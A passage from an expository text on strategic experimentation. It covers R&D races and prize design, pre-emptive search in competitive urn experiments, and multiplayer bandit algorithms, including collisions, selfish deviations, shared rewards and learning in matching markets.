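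The experiment gave participants little reason to look for the best equilibrium. In a pair, each person would earn about 1,699 points on average in that equilibrium, compared with 1,688 to 1,691 in the Markov equilibria. At the exchange rate used, the difference was about ten Australian cents.

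## Races in which the first success takes the prize

When learners share their discoveries, one learner's success benefits all of them, but in a race it ends the others' search or makes it less valuable. Patents, research prizes and credit for a discovery all have this effect.

### A simple race

Suppose several learners work on the same project, which may be good or bad. Effort costs c per unit of time. A good project succeeds at rate λ for each learner working on it, and a bad one never succeeds. The first success wins a prize V and ends the race. Everyone hears of it at once, and the losers gain nothing but also lose nothing beyond their effort. If p is the shared belief that the project is good, effort pays while

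pλV > c,

so the learners stop when the belief falls to c/(λV).

Suppose the prize is 1, a good project succeeds twice a year on average, each year of work costs 0.4, and the learners start with a belief of 0.9 that the project is good. They stop when that belief falls to 0.2, which takes 1.79 years of combined effort without a success. A lone learner would work for up to 1.79 years, and two learners for up to 0.90 years each. Either way, the chance of a success is 0.875.

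Free-riding disappears because a loser gains nothing from the winner's discovery. A rival's effort also doesn't make a learner's own effort less productive, because the learner knows during the race that nobody has won yet, and the chance of two successes at the same instant is negligible.

Halac, Kartik and Liu (2015) derive this stopping rule in *Contests for Experimentation* and show that it is best for society when the prize V equals the social value of a success. Learners search for too long if the prize is larger and give up too soon if it is smaller.

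### What the loser gets

A race usually leaves its losers better or worse off than when they started. In Wu's race, where learners can fall back on a routine project, a breakthrough can change the losers' income as well as the winner's.

Suppose two firms each earn 1 a year from an existing drug, and each gives up this income while it works on a new one. If the idea is good, each firm working on it has a breakthrough once a year on average. The discount rate is also 1 per year, so a permanent income of 1 a year has a present value of 1. A breakthrough raises the firms' joint income from 2 to 6 a year.

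A cooperating pair would count the whole gain of 4. At belief p, a year of effort costs 1 and brings the pair 4p, so they would stop at p = 1/4. A competing firm counts only what it would gain by winning. The table shows how the division of the 6 affects its search.

| Winner earns | Loser earns | Competing firms stop at a belief of | Chance of missing a good idea, starting from 1/2 | Amount of search |
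|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | between 1/5 and 1/6 | 20–25% | too much |
| 5 | 1 | 1/4 | 33% | enough |
| 4 | 2 | 1/3 | 50% | too little |
| 3 | 3 | 1/2 | 100% | too little |

In the first row, the winner takes over the loser's business. Winning is worth 5 to a firm, but 1 of that comes from its rival. At a belief of 0.2, a year of effort costs 1 and brings the pair an expected gain of only 0.8, but the firm making the effort breaks even. The search can continue below this belief because a firm's income is at risk while its rival is searching, and each failure makes both firms more pessimistic, which brings the rival closer to quitting. Each firm may therefore continue down to a belief of 1/6 as long as the other does.

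In the last two rows, the loser gains too, so each firm is tempted to leave the work to the other. With an equal split, firms with an initial belief of 1/2 never begin, although a cooperating pair would.

Wu proves that competing learners search as much as a cooperating group if, and only if, a breakthrough leaves the losers exactly as well off as before. If s is a learner's income from the routine project, l is a loser's income after the breakthrough, B is any lump sum the loser receives and r is the discount rate, the condition is

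l + rB = s.

The winner's payoff does not affect whether competing firms stop exploring earlier or later than cooperating ones, because a larger reward for the winner raises a firm's gain from winning and the group's gain from a breakthrough by the same amount. If the winner earned 9 and the loser 1, a competing firm and a cooperating pair would both stop at a belief of 1/8.

The simple race meets the condition because its losers lose nothing. But in Wu's model, winner-takes-all contracts lead to too much search because the winner also takes the losers' previous income. Adding learners does not affect whether the condition holds, but it worsens any existing inefficiency.

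The condition is an exact equality, so it will almost never hold by chance, but a contract can make it hold. When a new drug destroys its rivals' sales, a regulator could make the winner compensate each loser for the lost income. When a discovery benefits everyone, the losers should pay the winner instead. In one of Wu's examples, people fishing in a lake that may have no fish can each put money into a pot that goes to whoever makes the first catch. These payments work even if the learners cannot observe one another's effort. If nobody can tell who made the breakthrough, as when mathematicians prove a theorem together, the group can share part of the reward according to how much effort each was making at that moment.

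Wu's contracts work when learners have different amounts of time or money to invest, but not when they differ in ability. Learners with different abilities should stop at different times, and a single bonus for the winner cannot give each of them the right incentive.

### Hiding successes and sharing the prize

Halac and colleagues consider a designer who has a fixed prize to offer and wants to maximize the chance of a success. The designer decides how to share the prize and when to announce successes. Learners work in secret, and only the designer and the successful learner see a success.

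Changing only one of these rules does not help. If the first success takes the whole prize but the designer keeps it secret, each learner knows the race may already be over, so it works less. If the designer announces each success but splits the prize among all who succeed by a deadline, the only additional effort comes after the first success, when the designer no longer needs it.

Hiding successes and sharing the prize equally can together help. Suppose two learners have each worked for as long as they would in the simple race, and neither knows whether the other has succeeded. If the rival has failed, further effort only breaks even. If the rival has succeeded, the project is certainly good, and a second success earns half the prize. Further effort is therefore worthwhile if λV/2 is greater than c. Halac and colleagues prove that, with two learners, a hidden contest with equal shares does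 better than a public race exactly when this condition holds.

In the example, λV/2 is 1 and c is 0.4, so the hidden contest is more likely to produce a success. Each learner works for up to 1.35 years instead of 0.90, and the chance of a success rises from 0.875 to 0.896. The chance of missing a good project falls from 2.8% to 0.4%. But the expected cost of effort rises from 0.25 to 0.44, mostly because learners go on working after a rival has succeeded. Once that cost is counted, the hidden contest is better only if a success is worth more than about nine times the prize. The design therefore suits discoveries worth far more than the prize, and Halac and colleagues suggest medical innovation as an example.

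The hidden contest's advantage comes entirely from learning. If everyone knew that the project was good, there would be no bad news to hide, and a public race would be at least as good. With N > 2 learners, the hidden contest is sure to do better if λV/N > c. In intermediate cases, the best design can be a public race until a certain date, followed by a hidden contest with equal shares.

When λV/N is greater than c, a successful learner does better to keep its success secret. Revealing it would not discourage the rivals and leave the learner a larger share, because learning that the project is good would make them work harder.

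### Dead ends that nobody reports

Secrecy about failures can also waste effort. A firm that discovers a line of research is a dead end may gain if its rivals continue with it. Ufuk Akcigit and Qingmin Liu modelled this in 2016 with two firms and two lines of research, one safe and one risky. The first firm to complete a line gets all the profit from it, and only the risky line can turn out to be a dead end. A firm that discovers a dead end moves to the safe line without telling its rival, which may spend months making the same discovery.

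A firm that finds a dead end can raise its chance of winning by keeping quiet. Suppose each firm working on the safe line completes it at a rate of once a year. If firm A reports the dead end, firm B joins it on the safe line immediately, and each has an even chance of winning. If A says nothing and B needs another half-year to find the dead end, A has a 39% chance of finishing before B starts and an even chance if it doesn't, or 70% in total. A's silence wastes half a year of B's work and delays the safe innovation.

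Silence can also make firms abandon the risky line too early. If A has announced nothing for a long time, B cannot tell whether A is still trying or has found a dead end and left. B grows more pessimistic about the risky line and more worried that A will succeed first on the safe one, so it may switch while the risky line is still worth pursuing. Akcigit and Liu find that both kinds of loss occur in equilibrium, and study a central arrangement that rewards firms for reporting their results.

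### Races with two stages

When one competitor succeeds partway through a race, its rivals learn that the project is feasible but also fall behind. Dosis and Muthoo (2019), in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, model two firms that must each complete a research stage and then a development stage. The first to complete both gets a patent. The technology is either good or bad for both firms, so once one firm completes the research stage, both know that the technology is good.

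Suppose a period of full effort costs 1 and completes a stage with probability 0.1 if the technology is good. When one firm is ahead, a period of effort gives the other a 9% chance of catching up before the leader finishes, and continuing is worth the cost only if the patent is worth more than about 32.7.

In this race, a more valuable patent can make it less attractive to complete the research stage first. If the patent is worth 32, the firm that falls behind quits, and the leader's position is worth 22. If the patent is worth 33, the firm that falls behind stays in, and the leader's position is worth only 17.4. For a firm working alone on research, the lowest belief at which one more trial covers its cost therefore rises from 0.45 to 0.57. Dosis and Muthoo conclude that lowering the value of a product can increase experimentation.

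They also find that firms search too much once one of them has reached development, because neither counts the harm its success does to the other. While both are still in research, they may search too much or too little. Older models of patent races, in which firms knew from the start that the project was feasible, mostly predicted too much investment. *Strategic Experimentation with Heterogeneous Agents and Payoff Externalities* similarly finds that two learners who differ in how fast they learn duplicate each other's work and explore risky arms too much.

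In a real race, the good news in a rival's success can outweigh the discouragement. In 1986, Bednorz and Müller announced a ceramic that was superconducting at 35 kelvin, which had seemed impossible. According to Dosis and Muthoo, physicists concluded that other such materials must exist, and hundreds of scientists joined the race after a second group reported superconductivity at about 90 kelvin.

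### Claiming an option before a rival does

Sometimes every option is visible from the start, and the fastest learner gets to choose first. Someone who inspects every flat carefully before buying may lose the best one to another buyer. A learner that stops exploring early to avoid such a loss is pre-empting its rival.

In *Rivals in the dark*, Phillips, Hertwig and colleagues (2014) studied pre-emption with a game in which two players face two urns filled with numbered balls. In each round, each player draws a ball from either urn, looks at the number and puts the ball back. Draws are free. As soon as one player stops, that player chooses an urn and the other player gets the remaining one. Each then receives the average value of the balls in their urn. If both stop at once and want the same urn, chance decides who gets it.

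If a player who chooses first after n draws picks the better urn with probability q, the other player gets it with probability 1 − q. If the draws are informative at all, q is above one half, so it is better to choose first. Against a rival who plans ten draws, the best plan is nine, because it gives almost as much information and the first choice. But the rival can then do better with eight, and so on down to one.

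Phillips and colleagues simulated many versions of the game and found that a player who knows the rival's plan should draw one ball fewer than the rival. A player who does not know the plan should draw far fewer than they expect the rival to draw, because overestimating the rival's draws by one is worse than underestimating them by any amount.

The argument fails if a single draw is misleading. Suppose one urn has 95 balls worth 1 and five worth −100, and the other has 95 balls worth −1 and five worth 100. The averages are −4.05 and 4.05. A player who draws once, keeps the urn if the number is positive and otherwise takes the other urn will choose the worse one 95% of the time. It would be better to let the rival choose first. Phillips (2014), in *Adaptive Information Search and Judgment Strategies in Solitary and Competitive Tasks*, calls environments where one draw is a useful guide "one-sample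 friendly" and shows that they must satisfy strict conditions.

### How much people searched

Phillips's thesis, which reprints the study, reports that students who played alone drew a median of 18 balls before choosing, while those who faced a rival drew a median of one. Players who chose first earned less than solitary players but more than their slower rivals.

Unlike solitary players, rivals not only competed but also had to wait for their partner's decisions. Markant, Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *To act fast or to bide time?*, controlled for this with 84 pairs of people recruited online. Half of the pairs competed. In the other half, players saw and waited for each other's decisions, but both could take the same option. Each option gave a common outcome between −20 and 20 with probability 0.8 and a rare one between −200 and 200 with probability 0.2. Players knew these ranges and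 probabilities, so they knew they would learn a lot from a rare outcome.

| | Independent pairs | Competing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of draws | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| Share of games in which a player saw no rare outcome | 40% | 65% |
| Share of choices that went to the better option | 78% | 68% (first choosers only) |

The difference in choices was not statistically significant overall, but competing players who chose first became less likely to pick the better option over the eight games.

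Competing players seem to have learned to hurry. In the first game, the player who stopped first in each pair drew about as many times in independent pairs as in competing ones. After that, independent players searched a little longer and competing players searched less. The odds of a shorter search in the second game were 3.4 times as high after a game in which the chooser had been the slower player.

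### Was it a mistake to search so little?

With two options and two players, one player always ends up with the worse option. More search can change which player that is, but it cannot raise the pair's total earnings. Each player has an even chance of getting the better option whether both draw once or both draw 16 times, even though 16 draws would give a player choosing alone a 99% chance of finding it.

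A player who draws again risks letting the rival choose first. Markant and colleagues calculated how often an ideal player would pick the better option after different outcomes. From their figures, a player who chooses first gets the better option about 63% of the time after one draw and about 70% after one draw from each option. Waiting for the second draw therefore gains about 7 percentage points if the rival goes on for at least three draws. But if the rival stops after one draw, a player who waited has a 37% chance of getting the better option, compared with 50% for one who stopped at the same time. Even if every rival who continues past the first draw goes on for at least three, waiting is better only when the chance that the rival stops after one is below about a third. Against the opponents in these experiments, who often stopped after one or two draws, very short searches were probably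 sensible.

Players have less reason to hurry when there are more options than players. When two players choose from four, two options go unclaimed, so better information can raise both players' earnings. In a second study with 490 people, Markant and colleagues found that players averaged 2.4 to 2.8 draws with four options and 1.5 to 1.8 with two. With four options, the first player to choose had still seen no rare outcome in about half of the games. Showing players the value of the options they had chosen, or of both players' options, did not lengthen their search.

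In a third study, 120 people chose among four options and knew how many had a positive average value. They drew 2.7 times on average when only one did, and 2.3 times when three did. They may have expected rivals to take longer to find an attractive option when few were good. But people playing alone also search longer after bad outcomes, so the result does not prove that players were thinking about their rivals. Markant and colleagues then compared several models of players' round-by-round decisions. In the model that fitted best, players weigh the value of another draw against the risk that the opponent will choose first.

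Other tasks offer more evidence that people search too little against a rival. Steixner-Kumar, Rusch and colleagues compared people's choices with computed optimal play in *Humans depart from optimal computational models of interactive decisionmaking during competition*. Relative to optimal play, people gathered less information before committing when they competed than when they cooperated.

Hurrying can also harm people outside the race. In the urn game, one player's hasty choice leaves the better urn to the other, but a wrong scientific result can mislead everyone who relies on it. Tiokhin and Derex (2019), in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, studied the effect of competition using a task modelled on scientific publishing. Students uncovered tiles in a grid of 25 and guessed whether most were yellow or blue, gaining a point for a correct guess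 and losing one for a wrong guess. Some students played alone for 20 minutes, while others competed against the recorded guesses of an earlier player and scored nothing on a grid if that player had already guessed it correctly. The competing students uncovered fewer tiles and guessed less accurately. When students had to solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile, the evidence was inconclusive on whether competition made them work faster.

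## Arms that pay less when several learners use them

In a race, the first learner to succeed excludes the others. Often, though, an arm stays open to everyone and gives smaller rewards while several learners use it. Learners can then keep adjusting to one another, but each has to judge an arm from rewards that partly depend on who else was using it.

### What a zero means

In the radio model, learners that choose the same arm all get 0. A learner that sees only its own reward can't be sure whether a zero came from a collision or from the arm itself. Suppose one learner plays arm A, which gives a reward with probability 0.6, while another chooses between A and B with equal probability. If the first learner gets 0, the probability that there was a collision is 5/7.

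A run of zeros is more informative than a single zero. A learner alone on A would see five zeros in a row only 1% of the time, so after five it can be fairly sure that another learner has settled there. On an arm that pays with probability 0.05, it would need 90 zeros in a row to be as sure. In general, detecting an occupied arm takes about log(1/δ)/μ rounds, where μ is the arm's mean and δ the error probability, so arms with lower means take longer to check.

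Collisions also lower an arm's average reward. If four learners choose at random among ten arms, each has its arm to itself 73% of the time, so A averages 0.44 instead of 0.6 and B 0.36 instead of 0.5. Every arm's average shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same as long as all the learners keep choosing at random. If one learner settled on A early, A would look worthless to the rest. In the algorithm of *Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information* (2018), learners that have found the best arms therefore keep choosing at random until the slowest learner has found them too.

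A learner that can detect collisions can also use their frequency to estimate how many learners there are. If there are ten arms and every learner chooses uniformly at random, a learner collides in 27% of rounds when there are four learners and in 34% when there are five.

### Spreading out by random search

Suppose N learners know which N arms are best but cannot agree on who takes which. Under the Musical Chairs rule from *Multi-Player Bandits* (2015), each learner picks one of these arms at random in every round until it has one to itself, then stays there. Two learners on A and B pick different arms half the time, so on average they collide once before they separate, which reduces their combined reward by 1.1.

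Larger groups take longer to settle, but not much longer. While anyone is still searching, at least one of the N arms has no settled learner. A searching learner picks that arm with probability 1/N, and all the other searchers avoid it with probability at least 1/e, or 0.37. Each learner therefore searches for at most about 2.7N rounds on average, and the group's regret from the search is at most of order N². These bounds don't depend on the horizon or the gaps. With ten learners, each has less than a 1% chance of still searching after 117 rounds.

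If learners cannot detect collisions, each has to search until it gets a reward, which takes longer on arms that seldom give one. *Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information* bounds the chance that a learner is still searching after t attempts by e^(−tΔ/4N), where N is the number of learners and Δ is the gap in mean reward between the worst arm the group should use and the next best arm. With ten learners and a gap of 0.1, the bound falls to 1% after about 1,840 attempts.

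The search is slower still when it covers all the arms. Its regret then grows like 1/μ for the worst arm, and learners need to know in advance how low that arm's mean reward could be. *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Multi-Player Bandits without Collision Sensing Information* (2021) avoids this by having the learners find one good arm first. They then divide time into blocks of K rounds, where K is the number of arms. In each block, a learner without a rank plays the good arm in one round chosen at random. When it first gets a reward, that round's position in the block becomes its rank. Learners with different ranks can then rotate through all the arms without colliding.

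Rotation matters because learning which arms are best usually takes far longer than the search. Suppose two learners face A, B and a third arm, C, that gives a reward with probability 0.4. Each learner needs about 265 clean trials of B and 265 of C to confuse the two only 1% of the time.

| How the two learners explore | Rounds needed | Pair's regret |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random and discard collisions | 1,190 | 517 |
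| Rotate without colliding | 795 | 80 |
| Rotate and share results | 400 | 40 |

Learners who can detect collisions can share results without a separate channel. In rounds fixed in advance, one learner collides with another on purpose to send a 1 and stays away to send a 0. Boursier and Perchet explain in their survey that this lets a group match the lowest regret possible under a central controller. For A, B and C, that is about 5 ln T for the pair, or 46 over 10,000 rounds. Learners who ignore the information in collisions cannot do better than N times the central controller's regret. But the regret from sending messages grows quickly with the number of learners and arms, and Boursier and Perchet consider current algorithms far from usable in real networks.

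### Rigging the protocol

These results assume that every learner follows the agreed rules. Boursier and Perchet (2020), in *Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits*, asked what a learner could gain by breaking them.

Under Musical Chairs, a selfish learner could gain by sitting on A from the start. The learner that ends up on A earns 0.6 per round and the one on B earns 0.5, so each expects 0.55 before the search. Sitting on A from the start forces the other learner onto B and gains the selfish one 0.05 per round, or 500 over 10,000 rounds. Committing early risks picking the wrong arm, but this risk is small compared with the benefit of being first. Where learners share results, a selfish one can also report false results, or collide during other learners' messages without being identified.

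Taking turns removes the advantage of reaching the best arm first. If two learners alternate between A and B, each earns 0.55 per round on average. If one of them instead always plays A, it collides half the time and earns only 0.3. Boursier and Perchet use this idea in a protocol for learners who see both their own reward and what the arm would have given without a collision. The learners choose arms at random to estimate N, use Musical Chairs to get ranks, and then rotate over the N best arms. When it is a learner's turn to play the worst of these, it sometimes tries another arm that might be better.

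A learner that departs from this protocol gains at most order log T, even if it knows all the means beforehand. To reduce another learner's reward by 100, it has to give up about 83 of its own, again up to a term of order log T. The ratio is the mean of the worst arm in the rotation divided by that of the best, here 0.5/0.6. The group's regret from exploring is N times the controller's minimum. Estimating N and assigning ranks adds a term of order NK³ log T/μ, where μ is the worst arm's mean. This term can easily be the larger of the two.

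If learners always detect collisions, they can also punish cheating. A cheat can turn a 0 in someone's message into a 1 by colliding, but cannot turn a 1 into a 0, so when the receiver repeats each message back, the sender can tell if anyone has altered it. After any tampering, all the honest learners switch to punishment for the rest of the game.

Choosing arms at random does not always deter cheating. With two learners and arms worth 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05, a cheat who stays on the best arm while the other chooses at random earns 0.6 per round, more than the 0.5 it would earn by taking turns. In Boursier and Perchet's protocol, learners punish a cheat by playing better arms more often. In this example, the honest learner would play the best arm at least 63% of the time, which limits the cheat to 0.33. With at least three learners, the full protocol limits the gain from cheating to order log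 T, and the group's regret is close to that of a central controller.

When learners see only their own rewards, no protocol can both keep regret low and stop a selfish learner from gaining by deviating. If a selfish learner never leaves the best arm, the others get only zeros there, as if the arm never gave a reward. A low-regret protocol must make them abandon such an arm, so the selfish learner keeps the best arm to itself, and its gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds T.

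Learners can also cheat by lying about their rewards when the same arm pays them different amounts. Suppose Alice would earn 0.6 on arm A and 0.5 on arm B, while Bob would earn 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B. The pair earns the most, 1.4 per round, when Alice plays B and Bob plays A. But if Alice pretends that A pays her 0.9 and B pays her nothing, a protocol that maximises the total will give her A and leave Bob with B. She gains 0.1 per round, and the pair's total falls to 0.7. Boursier and Perchet proved that no protocol can both approach the best total in every such problem and resist lies like this.

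Boursier and Perchet therefore use a more modest benchmark, in which learners choose in random order and each takes its favourite remaining arm. Learners gain nothing by lying under this rule, but Alice and Bob would average a combined reward of only 1.05. When tastes differ only slightly, Boursier and Perchet's protocol has regret of order NK log T/Δ² + NK² log T against this benchmark, where Δ is the smallest gap between adjacent arms in a learner's ranking. The gain from cheating is again of order log T.

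### Splitting the reward

Learners on the same arm may share its reward instead of losing it, like the two foragers in Wolfe and Plotkin's model. Suppose three learners choose between arms worth 0.6 and 0.3. If two choose the first arm and one chooses the second, each earns 0.3. This is an equilibrium because nobody gains by moving. A learner that moved from the second arm to the first would get a third of 0.6, or 0.2, and one that moved the other way would get half of 0.3, or 0.15. No other split is an equilibrium. With all three on the first arm, each earns 0.2 and could earn 0.3 by switching. With two on the second arm, each of them earns 0.15 and could earn 0.3 by joining the first.

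*Competing for Shareable Arms in Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for any number of arms. The number of learners on an arm with mean μ is μ/z, rounded down, where z is the highest value at which these numbers add up to at least N. In the example, z is 0.3, which puts two learners on the arm with mean 0.6 and one on the arm with mean 0.3. The theorem assumes that no two possible shares are equal. The example breaks this assumption, since 0.6/2 = 0.3/1, but the formula still gives the right split.

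An equilibrium can leave good arms unused. With three learners and arms worth 1, 0.4 and 0.2, two learners share the first arm in equilibrium and one takes the second, for a total of 1.4. If one of the two sharing the first arm moved to the third, the total would rise to 1.6, but that learner's reward would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the best total to the equilibrium total, here 1.14. Xu and colleagues prove that it stays below 2 in this model.

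Learners who don't know the means have to learn the equilibrium while they play. Xu and colleagues assume each learner sees both its own reward and the arm's total reward. The learners rotate through the places in the equilibrium they currently estimate, which in the example means two turns on the first arm and one on the second. On its turn in the worst place, a learner sometimes tries an unused arm that might be worth more.

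In the long run, only the unused arms add to regret, at a rate per learner of

(z − μ) / kl(μ, z) × log T

for each unused arm with mean μ. Here, regret compares each round's reward with the best the learner could have earned given where the others were. If the arms are worth 0.61, 0.3 and 0.11, only the third is unused, and the formula gives about 17 over 10,000 rounds. The number of learners affects this rate only through z, which falls as the arms get more crowded.

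The guarantee for any particular horizon is much weaker. Its constant grows with N³ and with the inverse square of the smallest difference between two possible shares. In the example, the shares 0.61/2 and 0.3 differ by 0.005, and the constant is about 130 million. In simulations with 10 arms and 500,000 rounds, the algorithm did better than this guarantee and had less regret than explore-then-commit. But when eight learners faced 25 arms and did not know how many learners there were, they were still out of equilibrium in about 14% of rounds.

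A selfish learner gains at most an amount of order log T by leaving this protocol, as in the model with collisions. The protection against spite is weaker. For each unit of loss a learner inflicts on another, it must itself lose at least the smallest difference between shares divided by z. This is 0.017 in the example, so the theorem does not rule out a learner inflicting a loss of 100 while losing less than 2 itself.

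### Learners who are not always active

Devices such as smart meters transmit only occasionally, so several can share a channel with few collisions. *Approximating Optimal Policies in Heterogeneous Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (Arroues-Paykin, Boursier and Perchet, 2026) studies learners who differ in how often they are active. Those who collide still get nothing, but because learners are not always active, an arm's average reward falls gradually as more learners use it.

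Suppose Alice is active in 40% of rounds, Bob is active in 10%, and the arms are worth 0.6 and 0.3. If both use the first arm, Bob earns 0.36 on average when he is active, because Alice is absent 60% of the time. Both do better there than they would alone on the second arm, so this is an equilibrium. It earns the pair 0.252 per round, while the best allocation, with Bob on the second arm, earns 0.27. The equilibrium falls short because Bob doesn't take into account what Alice loses when they collide.

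Arroues-Paykin and colleagues prove that such games always have an equilibrium in which every learner sticks to one arm, and that the price of anarchy has no upper limit. For example, if ten learners are each active half the time and one of two arms is vastly better than the other, all ten choose the better one. Exactly one of them is active in only 1% of rounds, and the best allocation earns at least 51 times as much as this equilibrium. Crowding does less harm when arms are similar and learners are not too numerous. For 90 learners who are each active 10% of the time on ten equally good arms, the best allocation earns at most 23% more than any equilibrium.

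These equilibria assume that everyone already knows the arms' means and how often each learner is active. Even with this knowledge, a central controller has no known way to find the best allocation quickly in every large case, because the problem is NP-hard. Placing learners on arms one at a time, from most to least active, each where it adds most to the total, guarantees about 61% of the best total. How such learners could learn the means without a controller is an open question, as is whether one could gain by deviating while they learn.

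### Arms that prefer some learners

In a labour market, a worker who gets two offers picks one, so only the rejected employer loses. *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets* (Liu, Mania and Jordan, 2019) treats employers as the learners and workers as the arms. Each arm has a fixed ranking of the learners, and when several learners choose the same arm, only the one it ranks highest gets a reward. Learners can value the same arm differently, and each finds out what an arm is worth to it only by being matched with it.

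The natural goal is a stable matching, in which no learner and arm both prefer each other to their current partners. A method that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962 finds one when everyone knows their own preferences. Each learner proposes to its favourite arm, and each arm keeps the best proposal it has and rejects the rest. Rejected learners propose to their next choice until no arm rejects anyone. Every learner then has the best arm it could have in any stable matching. Regret in these models is how far a learner's reward falls short of the reward from its arm in a stable matching.

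One learner's exploration can greatly reduce another's reward. Suppose A is worth 0.6 to Alice and 0.2 to Bob, while B is worth slightly less than A to Alice and 0.6 to Bob. In the stable matching, Alice has A and Bob has B. But because both arms prefer Alice, Bob is left with A if she mistakenly decides that she prefers B. The table shows the result when a platform gives each of them 265 trials of each arm, then fixes the matching for the rest of 10,000 rounds.

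| Value of B to Alice | Chance that she settles on B | Alice's regret | Bob's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 36 | 144 |
| 0.59 | 41% | 41 | 1,650 |

A lone learner that misses a small gap between two arms loses only that gap each round. Bob, however, loses 0.4 per round because Alice missed a gap of 0.01, which she would need about 26,000 trials of each arm to find reliably. Finding a gap of Δ takes about log T/Δ² trials, and another learner can lose far more than Δ in each one. The regret bounds for matching markets therefore contain 1/Δ² where a lone learner's contains 1/Δ.

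Exploration can also help others. If Bob preferred A too, Alice's trials of B would give him turns on A that he would never get in the stable matching, and his regret could be negative.

When a market has several stable matchings, a mistake can also become permanent. Liu and colleagues give an example with three learners, here called Alice, Bob and Carol, and arms 1, 2 and 3.

| Learner | Prefers arms in the order | | Arm | Prefers learners in the order |
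|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1, 2, 3 | | 1 | Bob, Carol, Alice |
| Bob | 2, 1, 3 | | 2 | Alice, Bob, Carol |
| Carol | 3, 1, 2 | | 3 | Carol, Alice, Bob |

With correct rankings, everyone gets their favourite arm. Suppose Carol wrongly ranks arm 1 above arm 3. She proposes to arm 1, which drops Alice for her. Alice goes to arm 2, which drops Bob for her, and Bob goes to arm 1, which drops Carol. Carol then gets arm 3, her true favourite, so the mistake doesn't lower her reward. But she never tries arm 1, so she never corrects the mistake, and Alice and Bob are stuck with their second choices. This happens even though all three rank the arms by upper confidence bounds, which would keep a lone learner from getting stuck. The matching is still stable, but it is the worse stable matching for the learners.

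### How quickly a market can learn

Liu and colleagues proved two bounds for markets where a platform collects the rankings and assigns the arms. Explore-then-commit has low regret even against each learner's best stable arm, but the platform must know the gap and the horizon. UCB does not require knowing the gap, but its regret is low only against the worst stable arm, as Carol's mistake shows.

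Early guarantees for learners without a platform were much weaker. *Bandit Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets* (2020) gives a simple UCB rule whose regret bound grows exponentially in N⁴, although the rule did far better in simulations. Kong and Li (2023) removed the exponential term in *Player-optimal Stable Regret for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets*. Their learners first explore, then make proposals by Gale and Shapley's method, and need neither a platform nor knowledge of the gap. Only gaps among a learner's N + 1 favourite arms affect the regret bound, because the other N − 1 learners can never occupy all of its top N.

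*Optimal Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Serial Dictatorship* (Wang and Li, 2025) was the first paper to match the known lower bound on regret for markets in which all arms rank the learners alike. The top-ranked learner faces an ordinary bandit problem, and each learner below it runs its own bandit algorithm on the arms that higher-ranked learners are not using. With 5 learners, 50 arms and a gap of 0.1, the paper's regret bound is about a fifth of Kong and Li's, ignoring constants. It is unknown whether learners can do as well in general markets.

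All these methods use trials on comparisons that may not matter. Suppose Alice prefers arm A to every other arm by 0.2, Bob prefers arm B by 0.2, and two other arms differ by 0.001. Matching Alice with A and Bob with B is stable whichever of the other two arms is better. In *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets via Super Stability* (Basu, 2025), the platform stops exploring as soon as some matching is stable under every ranking that the data still allow. The bound then depends on an "admissible gap", the smallest gap that the learners need to resolve when they choose the easiest sufficient set of comparisons. In the example, the factor 1/Δ² falls from a million to at most 25. Basu's method also works when the arms have to learn which learners they prefer.

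| Source | Conditions | Regret per learner grows like | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, explore-then-commit | Platform that knows Δ and T | K log T / Δ² | Best stable arm |
| Liu and colleagues, UCB | Platform | NK log T / Δ² | Worst stable arm |
| *Bandit Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets* | No platform | exponential in N⁴, times (log T)² / Δ² | Worst stable arm |
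| Kong and Li | No platform | K log T / Δ² | Best stable arm |
| Wang and Li | No platform, arms rank learners alike | N log T / Δ² + K log T / Δ | Only stable arm |
| Basu | Platform, both sides learn | K log T / (admissible gap)² | Worst stable arm |

The bounds are not strictly comparable, because Δ covers different sets of arms in different rows.

Two papers from 2026 change what learners can observe. *Islands of Stability* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same stopping idea when learners see only which of two options did better, as when a system routes questions among language models. *Two-Sided Time-Independent Regret for Matching Markets with Limited Interviews* (2026) allows a limited number of interviews, which stops regret from growing with the horizon.

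### Lying to the matchmaker

When all preferences are known, a learner cannot get a better arm from Gale and Shapley's method by lying about its preferences. This might not hold when learners discover their preferences over many rounds, because a learner could profit from its rivals' mistakes or even cause them.

Liu, Mania and Jordan show that a learner who deviates alone in their UCB market can exceed the total reward of its best stable arm by at most an amount of order log T. To get a better arm than its best stable one, the learner needs some other learner to rank arms wrongly. If the others all use upper confidence bounds, each kind of mistake happens only about log T/Δ² times. *Bandit Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets* reaches a similar conclusion without a platform.

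When arms have preferences, the simplest trick from the radio model, occupying a contested arm early, fails because the learner loses the arm as soon as one the arm prefers comes along. Learners might still gain in another way when there are several stable matchings. The bound for UCB guarantees each learner only its worst stable arm, and the total gap between that and its best stable arm grows in proportion to T. Liu, Mania and Jordan leave open whether a learner could secure the better arm by submitting false rankings.

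## Choosing a fixed exploration rate against a rival

In the models of collisions and split rewards, a learner can reach any arm in the next round. But an animal looking for a better feeding place has to travel there and usually eats nothing on the way. Wolfe and Plotkin included this loss of feeding time in a game where each learner chooses only its exploration rate.

### A reward at the end of a walk

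Two foragers start at one end of a line, at a site that pays 1 per step. A site d steps away pays R per step, and the sites in between pay nothing. The rewards never vary or run out. At each step, a forager moves to a random neighbouring site with probability ε. Otherwise it moves towards the best reward it has found so far, or stays put if it is already there. Two foragers at the same site split its reward. R is above 2, so half of the distant reward is still better than the near one. The examples below use a discount factor of 0.9998, which corresponds to a horizon of about 5,000 steps.

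A forager cannot calculate its best exploration rate because it does not know about the distant reward until it gets there. Wolfe and Plotkin treat the rate as a lifelong inherited trait that natural selection has adapted to the animal's surroundings. The best rate is the one that yields the most reward in a given environment.

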